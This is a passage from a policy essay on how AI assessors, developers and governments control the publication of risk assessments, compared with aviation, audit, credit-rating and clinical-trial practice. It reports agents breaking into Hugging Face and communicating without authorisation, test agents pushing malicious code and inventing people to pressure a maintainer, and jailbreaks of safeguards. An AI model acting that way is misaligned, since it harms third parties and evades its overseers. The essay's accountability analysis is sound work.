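OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives it as 7 to 13 July, the week from which almost all the evidence came. OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents had been communicating without authorisation during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither subject.

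As a result, only OpenAI reported on some of the most embarrassing matters. Forlini writes that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened, and that its monitoring systems had failed to alert the researchers running the test. She took this from OpenAI's report, which the company published the same day. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these facts, but the outside investigators had no mandate to check them.

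The investigators did not control their access to evidence either. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems, and they could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn even from its own researchers. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had a few days to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. METR warned that it had probably missed some mistakes in this analysis.

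Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its edition of the same report, includes a timeline of the drafts. The investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July and stayed until 31 July. On 1 August, they submitted a draft saying they could not reach confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete their data was. OpenAI sent comments the next day, and the investigators returned a heavily revised draft that evening.

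On 3 August, the investigators told OpenAI that it could either provide more data or have them publish sooner and describe the gaps. OpenAI preferred the faster option but invited them back on 5 and 6 August to continue their work. In a new draft on 7 August, the investigators warned that their transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their calculation and put the share at about 30 per cent. It then gathered a fuller set of transcripts, which the investigators analysed during a third visit on 15 and 16 August. They estimated that the final set captured a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the agents' main message board.

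Showing drafts to OpenAI improved the report. The investigators could not force the company to provide data, but they could tell readers what was missing. OpenAI may have found more transcripts because it did not want the public to read that the investigators had seen less than a third of the activity, or simply because it wanted a better investigation.

OpenAI sent further comments and redactions on 20 August, and the investigators returned the revised text the following night. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. Both sides tried to agree on how to mention the redactions. OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidential information and errors, and METR says it and Redwood made changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

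OpenAI read the investigators' drafts for more than three weeks and drew on their work for its own report, so it could prepare its account knowing what they would say. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no chance to correct or answer its account of the same events.

The three arrangements gave the companies these powers:

| | OpenAI's contract excerpts | Frontier Risk Report | Investigation at OpenAI |
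|---|---|---|---|
| What could the company see? | The text submitted for approval | A private report on itself, then the public draft one week before publication | Successive drafts between 1 and 21 August |
| What could it change? | Potentially anything, by making approval conditional | Non-public facts about itself; it could only comment on the rest | Non-public information, except the general scope and terms; it could only comment on the rest |
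| Could it stop publication? | Yes, by withholding written approval | No, but it could leave silently before approving the use of its information | METR describes no such right, but OpenAI could have removed most of the evidence |

### Whether the reports are independent

Some critics said the investigation at OpenAI should not be called independent. They argued that three people with six days and a fixed list of questions could not properly examine such a large incident. They also objected to OpenAI's power to delete information and its freedom to leave METR out of future investigations if it disliked this one. In their view, OpenAI gained a reputation for welcoming scrutiny without accepting much of it. Some wanted the investigators to have the powers of an accident investigation agency, with a law to compel companies to cooperate if they refuse.

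METR agreed with part of this criticism. It said its need for good relationships had influenced its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. It had also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. But it stood by its claims and conclusions on the seven questions, and thought OpenAI had been very forthcoming in its answers to METR.

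METR's assurance is a better answer to some criticisms than to others. Its staff know whether they believe what they published, and they would damage their own reputation by signing a false conclusion. But an accurate report can still mislead, for example by mentioning a serious failure only briefly near the end. METR does not say which passages it changed for emphasis or tone. Readers could judge those changes better if they could compare the draft with the final text, as they can with METR's two reviews of the Claude Opus 4.6 risk report.

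The worry about discouraging companies was reasonable in August 2026. OpenAI could have published only its own report, leaving the public with less data and no second opinion. But if an assessor softens its reports to keep being invited, companies learn to expect softer reports, and readers can't tell whether a mild passage describes a mild problem.

The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of cases in which agents clearly act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in more depth. If companies agreed to such a rule before an incident, they would have less freedom to refuse an inconvenient outside investigation afterwards. The rule would also need to specify who chooses the questions, because otherwise a company could accept an investigation of its AI agents but exclude its own decisions.

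### Evaluators inside the companies

By September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". In private, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. One source said Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed by 8 October.

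The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. Proposed precautions included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second rule could make it harder to compare companies, because nobody would see two of them from the inside during the same period.

Anthropic told Reuters that it did not seek significant control in every discussion. Evaluators it had worked with before could decide their own methods and conclusions and what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It would remove confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

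OpenAI's promise gives evaluators more freedom than its 2025 excerpts did, but how useful that freedom is depends on how contracts define confidential information. If a contract still treats everything an evaluator discovers in an unreleased model as confidential, OpenAI can remove the findings even without the right to approve the full text.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its own results. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says the team has company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications and can ask for deletions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of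 how its models are built. METR may describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

UA.News describes this as the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information than METR but can also publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, even though they know the fewest secrets. Anthropic's explanation to Reuters suggests that this rule depends more on trust than on how sensitive the information is. A new evaluator that hopes for more access may therefore hesitate to publish, or even submit, a very critical report.

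METR's agreement also weakens the case for mild terms. In March 2026, Anthropic had a right to veto METR's reviews. Seven months later it gave up its right to block METR's reports, so stricter terms did not make it withdraw. But Amodei had publicly promised this kind of independence in the meantime, and a company without such a promise might react differently.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November for a first phase of work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting voluntarily, but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Mowshowitz hoped that OpenAI would use the first phase as a step towards that access.

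### Proposed minimum terms

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term exactly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make it more precise.

At the first level, evaluators can question a model and read its answers but receive little other information, which might be enough for a small update to an existing model. At the second, they can also see some of the model's internal workings and receive substantial information about it, which would suit a model much more capable than its predecessor. At the third, they have full access to the model's internals, can train it further, and receive comprehensive information. The paper suggests this level for a very large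 advance in abilities or when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

The time evaluators are given also matters. Charnock and colleagues found that access before release ranged from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can repeat tests and correct faulty ones, so they are less likely to miss a dangerous ability or exaggerate one. The investigation at OpenAI supports this, since the team could not reach confident conclusions after its first visit.

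Longer evaluations take staff time and may delay a company's release. Evaluators with deeper access could also leak valuable information. Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and records of which files a visitor opened. A company can also appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation. These safeguards limit what evaluators can take away, so companies that use them should have less need to control what evaluators write.

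AEF-1, a proposed standard for outside evaluations, requires, as one of its minimum conditions, that evaluators have enough technical access to assess their subject. Evaluators with good access may still lack the right to publish their findings.

OpenAI has suggested that companies and assessors agree on scope and access before testing begins, and that they disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, according to Reuters. Under its proposal, assessors would control their findings, while companies could protect sensitive information. METR has called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public.

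According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has also published an open letter on conflicts of interest, arguing that evaluators working inside a company should have no other significant business with it. Anthropic's first choice for this role was Accenture, a consulting company with which it already runs a joint business group, and it pays Accenture directly for the evaluations. An evaluator in that position could lose much more than one contract by publishing a critical report, even if its agreement gave it complete editorial freedom.

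A workable minimum could combine METR's terms at Anthropic with a few additions. The contract should list the kinds of information the company may remove and state that an assessor's own test results are not confidential merely because the model is unreleased. The company should have a fixed number of days to comment, after which the assessor could publish. The assessor should always be free to name the questions it was not allowed to investigate and the data it did not receive. In a study of several companies, the assessor should publish the list of participating companies at the start.

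Even these terms would leave some disputes unresolved. A company might say that a sentence reveals how its model is built, while the assessor believes it mainly reveals a danger. Under METR's agreement with Anthropic, METR can tell the public that it disagrees with a deletion, but readers have to decide whom to believe without seeing the sentence. A regulator or an agreed arbitrator who could read the full text would be better able to settle the dispute.

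## How other fields let the assessed party comment without a veto

Air accident investigators, public auditors and credit rating agencies let the organisation they are judging respond before publication, but they don't need its consent to publish. In clinical trials, by contrast, drug companies have often held contractual rights to delay or block papers about their own products.

AI assessors could copy much of what the first three do, but the legal powers behind some of these procedures are harder to obtain. An accident investigator can take possession of wreckage, and a public auditor has a statutory right to an agency's records, whereas METR and similar organisations mostly see what a developer agrees to show them.

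### Draft reports on air accidents

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets out how countries investigate air accidents. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, but the airline may come from a second country and the aircraft from a third.

*Annex 13* (2024), maintained by the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, requires the investigating country to send its draft final report, including safety recommendations, to the airline's home country, the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and any other country that took part in the investigation. Recipients normally have 30 days to send "significant and substantiated comments", but the investigating country must extend this to 60 days if a recipient says it needs the time.

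The investigating country must then either amend the report to include the substance of the comments or, if the commenting country prefers, append them to the report. The appendix can include only specific technical points on which the two countries could not agree, not comments on style. If no comments arrive in time, the investigating country must issue the report unless the countries agree to a further extension.

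Airlines and manufacturers have a weaker position than governments. Annex 13 only recommends that they see the draft, and they should get it through their own governments. In its training slides, ICAO tells investigators to send the draft directly to a company only if the company's government does not acknowledge receiving it. Only governments have the right to an appendix, so a manufacturer that wants its objection published has to persuade its government to adopt it. The government's investigators may drop a weak complaint, but they may also be tempted to protect an important national company. AI developers, by contrast, send their comments straight to the assessor.

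An aircraft manufacturer can influence an accident investigation well before there is a draft report. Its government may appoint a representative, who can bring advisers proposed by the company. The representative can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses and attend meetings about the causes. The advisers take part under the representative's supervision. According to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, they can also help write the comments on the draft.

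A country whose citizens died in the accident can send an expert to the scene and receives the final report, but it has no automatic right to the draft. A country that supplies information at the investigators' request can join the investigation and receives the draft. If AI investigators followed the same rule, Hugging Face would have had a good claim to read the draft of the 2026 report on the break-in by OpenAI's agents, provided the investigators had asked for its records of the attack.

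Annex 13 also limits delay by the investigating country. That country should publish its report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise must issue a public progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. If neither appears within a reasonable time, another participating country can ask it for permission to publish the safety issues, and should go ahead if it gets no answer within 30 days. Investigators must also recommend urgent safety measures at any stage, so that disputes over a draft don't delay them.

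An AI contract could likewise treat a developer's silence after a fixed period as permission to publish. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts set no deadline for the company to answer. Thirty days may be too long for AI, because a developer may replace a model within months, while airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades. METR gave the companies in its Frontier Risk Report one week.

The rule on comments is not strongly enforced. In December 2022, Ethiopian investigators published their final report on the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX without the latest comments from US investigators, who had asked for them to appear with the report. The US investigators published the comments on their own website. A large AI developer can publish its own comments even more easily, which weakens the argument that it needs a veto to protect itself from an unfair report.

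### Company experts in American investigations

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) handles roughly 2,500 cases a year, about four-fifths of them in aviation. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees and relies on manufacturers, airlines and other organisations for technical help. It calls these organisations parties to the investigation.

The investigator in charge chooses the parties from organisations whose staff, activities or products were involved in the accident. Only the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, has a right to take part. For everyone else, participation "is a privilege and confers no rights", according to NTSB guidance. Parties must send technical specialists, not lawyers or representatives of insurers or claimants. Where practicable, they must also exclude anyone directly involved in the accident.

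The specialists work in groups, each under a chair who writes a factual report. The parties in the group check that report for accuracy, and the NTSB places it in a public file. The parties then have no role in the analysis or in writing the final report, but they may submit their own view of the probable cause and safety recommendations by a set date. The NTSB adds these submissions to the public file. The board members decide on the final report at a public meeting, where the parties cannot interact with them.

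A manufacturer can therefore check the facts but can't negotiate the conclusions. It can argue for a different cause, but only under its own name in a public document. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research showed OpenAI drafts of their whole report. Under this procedure, OpenAI would instead have checked a factual account of the transcripts and then filed its own explanation of what its agents had done.

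The NTSB's approach depends on separating facts from analysis, which is often harder with AI. The number of messages that agents exchanged is a fact, while their reason for attacking a company is an interpretation. Whether an agent "hid" an action is in between. Excluding the manufacturer's engineers from the analysis also has a drawback, since they might notice a mistaken inference about a part they designed. Annex 13 is more permissive and lets the representatives of the manufacturer's country join discussions of the analysis.

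Under the NTSB's (2022) rules, a company marks each page that it thinks contains a trade secret or confidential commercial information. The agency may still publish the information if needed to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or its statement of the probable cause. The company gets at least ten days' notice and can comment first, but the NTSB decides whether to publish. In METR's investigation at OpenAI, OpenAI made that decision.

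METR could not simply adopt the NTSB's rule, because Congress authorized the NTSB to disclose commercial secrets, while METR has signed contracts that forbid such disclosure. A developer could agree to a weaker version, in which an arbitrator decides whether a key finding would still be supported without the disputed passage.

AI developers and their assessors could adopt another NTSB rule by contract alone. The rule requires a party that reviews its own procedures because of an accident to tell the NTSB and hand over the findings. If OpenAI had had such a duty to METR and Redwood Research, they would have seen its findings on the Hugging Face incident before publication and could have pointed out mistakes.

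### The sanctions against Boeing

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in Portland, Oregon. Two days later, Boeing signed an agreement to become a party to the investigation. Such an agreement forbids a company to release information from the investigation or offer opinions on the cause, even off the record. The company may share information with its own staff who need it to fix a safety problem.

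The NTSB reminded Boeing of these rules in March. On 25 June, a senior Boeing executive, Elizabeth Lund, gave journalists unpublished information at a briefing and speculated about possible causes. Two days later, the NTSB (2024) wrote to Boeing's chief executive that some of this information was inaccurate or unknown to the investigators. Boeing had also presented the investigation as a search for the person responsible for the work on the door plug, although the NTSB looks for causes and does not assign blame.

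The NTSB considered removing Boeing from the investigation, but let it remain a party and stopped giving it the information investigators were producing. The NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) adds that the agency would subpoena the company to appear at an August hearing, where Boeing, unlike the other parties, could not question other participants. The NTSB also reported the matter to the Department of Justice, which was already investigating Boeing over its conduct before two earlier fatal crashes.

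The NTSB could shut Boeing out because it did not depend on the company's goodwill. Its investigators can enter an accident site, copy records, question anyone with relevant knowledge and ask a court to enforce a subpoena. They risked losing some expert help, but they could still compel Boeing to produce evidence.

An AI assessor that excluded a developer for talking to the press would probably also lose access to the evidence. Unlike wreckage, which can sit in a government hangar, the transcripts of an AI incident are on the developer's servers. Even the investigators OpenAI invited in 2026 had to wait for most of the transcripts.

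A ban on public comments stops a company from establishing its own version of events before the investigators have finished. In AI, it could also delay warnings that other developers need about a new kind of attack. An agreement could let the company publish urgent technical warnings but forbid it to comment on causes. Without subpoena power, though, the assessor's main response to a breach would be to disclose it publicly.

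### Published replies to public audits

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and shows the agencies its drafts. Its 2004 protocols gave an agency 7 to 30 calendar days to comment, depending on the work and on what Congress needed. The protocols that replaced them (GAO, 2018) describe an exit conference, where auditors and officials can go over the facts.

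The U.S. Code's *Availability of draft reports* lets the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) give an agency more than 30 days to comment on a draft report only if the agency shows that it needs the time and that the delay is likely to make the report more accurate. The GAO may not delay a report because an agency has failed to comment.

The GAO can change its report in response to the agency's comments. PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §718*, a guide to the same law, explains that the final report must then identify any major finding, conclusion or recommendation that changed and give the reason. The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators get a fixed 30 days to comment on audits of them, and the law also requires the GAO to include their written comments.

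The GAO's own professional standards, known as the Yellow Book, lead to much the same result in other audits. Auditors include the agency's written comments, or a summary of them, in the report. They change the report if they think an objection is valid and explain why if they disagree. The agency's letter often appears in an appendix, with the auditors' response next to it or in the main text.

Suppose the imagined assessor who found that a model broke into fourteen of forty simulated networks worked this way. The developer objects that in three of the fourteen, the model got past the login page but found nothing of value. The assessor prints the objection, replies that a criminal would still have got in, and leaves the figure at fourteen. A reader who agrees with the developer can subtract three. If the assessor changed the figure to eleven, it would have to disclose the change and say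 that the developer had suggested it.

This would suit AI assessments well, because an assessor and a developer can agree to it by contract, without any legal powers. People who read the criticism would also see the developer's answer. METR and Anthropic came close with the two reviews of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, which let readers see what had changed between the versions. But those were reviews of Anthropic's report, so they did not test what happens when a company objects to an assessor's own findings.

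A developer's most persuasive objection may depend on a monitoring system that it doesn't want to describe in public. It could give the assessor the details in private and publish a shorter reply, which readers would have to take partly on trust. A company with a large staff could also send a small assessor fifty pages of objections the day before publication. Limiting objections to specific, unresolved technical points, as Annex 13 does, would help, and so would setting a maximum length.

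The GAO has much more secure access than an assessor invited by an AI developer. It can go to court if an agency refuses to hand over records, and an agency that dislikes its last audit cannot choose another auditor for the next one, whereas a developer can replace the assessor it invited. Readers can see from published comments what the two sides disagreed about, but not which criticisms the assessor left out to keep its access.

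### One working day to correct a credit rating

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a company or government is to repay its debts. A lower rating can make borrowing more expensive, so the borrower has a strong interest in both the rating and its timing.

The European Union's 2009 regulation on credit rating agencies required them to inform the rated company at least 12 hours before publishing a rating, a period that could fall entirely overnight. A 2013 amendment changed this to at least one full working day and required the notice to arrive during the company's working hours. The agency has to give the main grounds for the rating so that the company can point out factual errors.

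The company has no right to a different grade or to have its objections printed. However, the agency must state whether it showed the company the rating and whether it then amended the rating before publication. This is less informative than the GAO's statement of changes, because readers learn that something changed but not necessarily what or why. Many AI assessments don't disclose even this much, though it would take only a sentence. EU law also treats an unpublished rating as inside information, so trading on it is illegal.

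A company knows its own accounts, so a day is long enough for it to notice that an agency has misread a debt figure. A day would also be enough for an AI developer to correct a model's version number. But in the imagined case, the developer's staff would need to examine the test records to discover that a faulty setting had cut off the model's answers in six tests, and the assessor would then have to repeat those tests.

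One solution is for the developer to check the evidence and the text at different times. It could examine the test settings and raw results while the assessor is still working, then see a summary of the conclusions a day before publication. This would give it plenty of time to find technical faults but very little to bargain over the wording. The rating rule also has a weakness that AI assessors should recognise. Rated companies usually pay the agencies, so an agency may soften a grade in advance to keep a client, and a short comment period does not prevent this.

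### Drug companies' control over trial results

A company that sponsors a clinical trial usually supplies the drug and pays for the work, while doctors at hospitals and universities treat the patients. An ethics committee approves the trial's plan, called the protocol, before the trial starts, and the protocol may include the rules on who can publish. Researchers have compared protocols with the papers that followed.

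*Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche et al., 2006) examined 44 trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols (91 per cent) constrained publication. In half of the 44, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published papers mentioned the constraints.

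A larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda and colleagues, 2016), examined 647 protocols from 2000 to 2003 for trials with industry involvement in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. It found a publication agreement in 456 of them. In 393 of those, or 86 per cent, the company had a right to disapprove manuscripts or at least to review them. This figure includes companies that could only read and comment, so it doesn't show how common vetoes were. Of the 268 published trials whose agreements the researchers could read, 197 did not mention the agreement in the paper.

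Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005) surveyed administrators at 107 American medical schools for *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*. More than 85 per cent said their office would not let a trial's sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish the results. But half would let the sponsor write the first draft, which may give it nearly as much influence over how the paper presents the results.

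A sponsor's veto can keep a sound result from the public for years. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, compared a leading brand of thyroid drug with cheaper versions and found them equivalent. Her contract with the brand's manufacturer required the company's written consent to publish. *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, accepted her paper, but the company then threatened legal action, and she withdrew it in January 1995. The company relented after press coverage, and the paper appeared in 1997. Several of OpenAI's 2025 excerpts contain a similar requirement of written approval, though no public evidence shows that OpenAI has used it to suppress a finding.

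The effect of such clauses across medicine is much harder to measure. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the published results of 74 antidepressant trials with the US drug regulator's assessments. The regulator had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, only three were published as the regulator saw them, 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive, and 22 were not published. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, while the regulator's figure was 51 per cent.

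Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors and researchers had held back the unfavourable results or journals had rejected them, so the study does not prove that contractual vetoes caused the gap. It does show how far published findings can differ from the full set. The gap was visible only because companies had to report all their trials to a regulator. No such archive exists for outside tests of AI models. If a developer withheld consent for a report, or silently withdrew from an assessment, as METR's pilot allowed, later researchers would have nothing to compare with the public record.

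Medical journals responded partly by refusing to publish unregistered trials. Since 2005, leading journals have required researchers to enter a trial in a public register before enrolling the first patient, so that anyone can see when a completed trial has no published results. AI assessors could register each evaluation before it begins, listing the developer's name, the questions and the planned publication date. But many assessors publish on their own websites, where no editor can reject an unregistered report. Pressure to register would have to come from funders, governments that rely on the reports, or assessors who refuse to start work without an entry.

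## How governments clear their own AI assessments

A government institute's superiors may be able to stop it from publishing an AI risk assessment. The institute belongs to a department that answers to a minister, and other departments may want to read the draft because it affects their work. The institute still depends on developers for access to their models, but ministers and officials also have policies to defend. Clearance usually happens in private within one government, unlike the climate panel's summaries, which many governments approve line by line in a joint meeting.

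The British and American governments have published much more about how they test AI models than about who approves the results. Some American procedures for other scientific subjects are better documented, and they show how clearance can affect a report.

### UK AISI's checks before publication

It isn't entirely clear which department UK AISI now reports to. In August, Dunton (2026) described it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, and the institute's website still did at the end of November. But by September the AI minister held posts in both the Cabinet Office and a newly named business and science department, according to correspondence published by UK Parliament. A Cabinet Office spokesperson also responded on the institute's behalf in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as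 Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

As part of its scientific checks, the AI Security Institute has staff write and approve a draft report of the results before they receive the model, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). The draft describes the tests, the scoring rules and the kinds of headline statement to expect. Research directors and outside advisers can comment while there is still time to change an experiment. Staff settle the final prompts later, because they need the model to tune them.

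AISI compares this to preregistration, in which scientists commit to a method before they see the data. Suppose the imagined assessor, whose model broke into fourteen of forty simulated networks, were a government institute. It would have defined a break-in, and decided how many would count as real help to criminals, before anyone knew the result. If an official who disliked the conclusion then proposed a more lenient definition, colleagues would notice. Outsiders would notice too if the institute published the early draft alongside the final report.

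AISI's quickest tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests that need many human experts can take several weeks. The institute wants time to report its findings to the developer before the model's launch, so that the developer can still fix weaknesses. In the post that gives these times, it doesn't say whether developers see the text it intends to publish, how long they have to comment or whether they can ask for deletions.

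AISI wants to tell companies enough for them to trust its results without revealing its full testing methods. In 2024 it was still working out how to tell a developer about a finding that affected national security. It divides its staff into groups that see only the information they need, and uses code names for the main companies and for each pre-launch test. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the New York Times agreed for safety reasons not to name a model that the institute had tested.

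AISI's account of its quality checks does not explain whether a minister, a press office or government lawyers must also approve a report. The British government's *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government* protect the freedom of independent advisers to publish advice that seems to contradict policy, but they exclude civil servants, including AISI's researchers.

The first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, gives some idea of how the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology divide the work. The AI Security Institute factsheet describes the government as the publisher and says the institute's findings also go to AI companies, national security partners and other countries. In the department's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister praised the Trends Report and the department stressed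 that it was not meant to make policy recommendations. Ministers have less reason to object when researchers recommend nothing, but the public then doesn't get advice from the people who know the evidence best.

The department's announcement presented the improvement in safeguards as its first finding. Testers had needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a later model, roughly 40 times as long. The department also acknowledged that testers could still get past the safeguards of every system. Both statements can be true, and a press office can change readers' impression by choosing which to put first, without changing the report.

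Ministers can also influence assessments long before there is a draft by choosing which risks an institute studies, which leaves them less need to edit its conclusions. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute and would not look into freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias or discrimination.

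### The report on AISI's own incident

In the summer of 2026, AISI had to report on a failure in one of its own tests. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, after deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

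AISI published its account within nine days of the discovery. It first notified GitHub, the website where most of this had happened, and contacted other people affected. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service and helped remove what they had left behind. A reader who summarised the technical report in a comment under Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) added that AISI had quickly brought in the developers, British cyber security bodies and CAISI. They could all have helped with the response without seeing a draft. In its public summary, AISI does not say who read the text before publication or who approved it.

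In that summary, AISI admitted several mistakes. It had no system for watching this test as it ran, so it noticed the agents' traffic through general monitoring. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by the intended route. AISI had also gone too long without revising its old judgement that internet access was an acceptable risk. But it called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", and readers can't tell whether a researcher or a press officer wanted that phrase.

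Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools. An institute that investigates itself has trouble answering such suspicions, even if it is honest. The AI Security Institute (AISI) said it intended to work with METR on an independent review, whose scope they were still discussing when the report came out. Publishing first and arranging the outside review later made sense because other testers might have been running similar exercises with the same settings. In October, AISI published its own further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

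### The letter to the Prime Minister

The four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is dated Sunday 29 November and lists the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, as its authors. Burnham quoted it to a committee of MPs on Monday, and the Prime Minister's Office put it online at 15:24 that afternoon. At 19:49 the office added Burnham's two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

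The government's web pages do not show who wrote the first draft of the letter, whether anyone outside the institute reviewed it or whether other departments cleared it. The one day between sending and publication left little time for a formal review, but colleagues could have worked on the text for weeks beforehand. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham had spoken to the institute "over recent days", so he may have known roughly what would be in the letter.

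The institute and the Prime Minister's staff have also overlapped. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) announced that AISI's chief technology officer would split her time between the institute and Downing Street. She was to report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. The arrangement can help a prime minister understand technical advice, but it makes it harder to distinguish the institute's view from that of the Prime Minister's office.

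The directors' letter was not reassuring, whatever clearance it went through. The directors wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also wrote that AI systems capable of improving themselves without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", but Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) attributes the same words to Burnham. The letter is public, so readers can check whose words they are.

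But the warning also suited the Prime Minister, who used it to call for an international agreement on AI. A Politico journalist quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought Downing Street felt it had to "show that it has a grip on the issue". We can therefore learn little from this letter about whether the government would publish one it found inconvenient. The government could promise to publish all such letters within, say, 60 days and mark where it had removed text for security reasons, but the directors might then write more cautiously or give their frankest advice by phone.

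### CAISI and the unpublished red-teaming report

CAISI, the American counterpart of UK AISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By the end of November 2026, the Associated Press was calling the American equivalent of UK AISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably a newer name for the same body. CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

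CAISI and AISI have published several joint evaluations, including tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in 2026. A joint evaluation may need clearance from two governments, which can delay publication. It is also harder to suppress quietly, because officials in another country know what the tests found.

In July 2025, the White House instructed CAISI to study Chinese models. That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as evidence that American AI was dominant. Politicians therefore influenced which models CAISI studied and how the public heard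 about the results, although there is no public evidence that they changed any figures.

NIST's editorial board reviews its technical publications. CAISI's announcements do not make clear whether evaluations of individual models go to that board, or whether the Commerce Department and the White House must approve them too.

NIST also held back at least one AI report, according to an August 2025 article by Will Knight in WIRED. The report covered an exercise that NIST had helped to organise in October 2024. Over two days at a security conference in Virginia, teams of researchers attacked several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave, such as by leaking personal information. They also found that some categories in NIST's guide to AI risks were too vague to use. NIST had the report ready by the end of the Biden administration but did not publish it.

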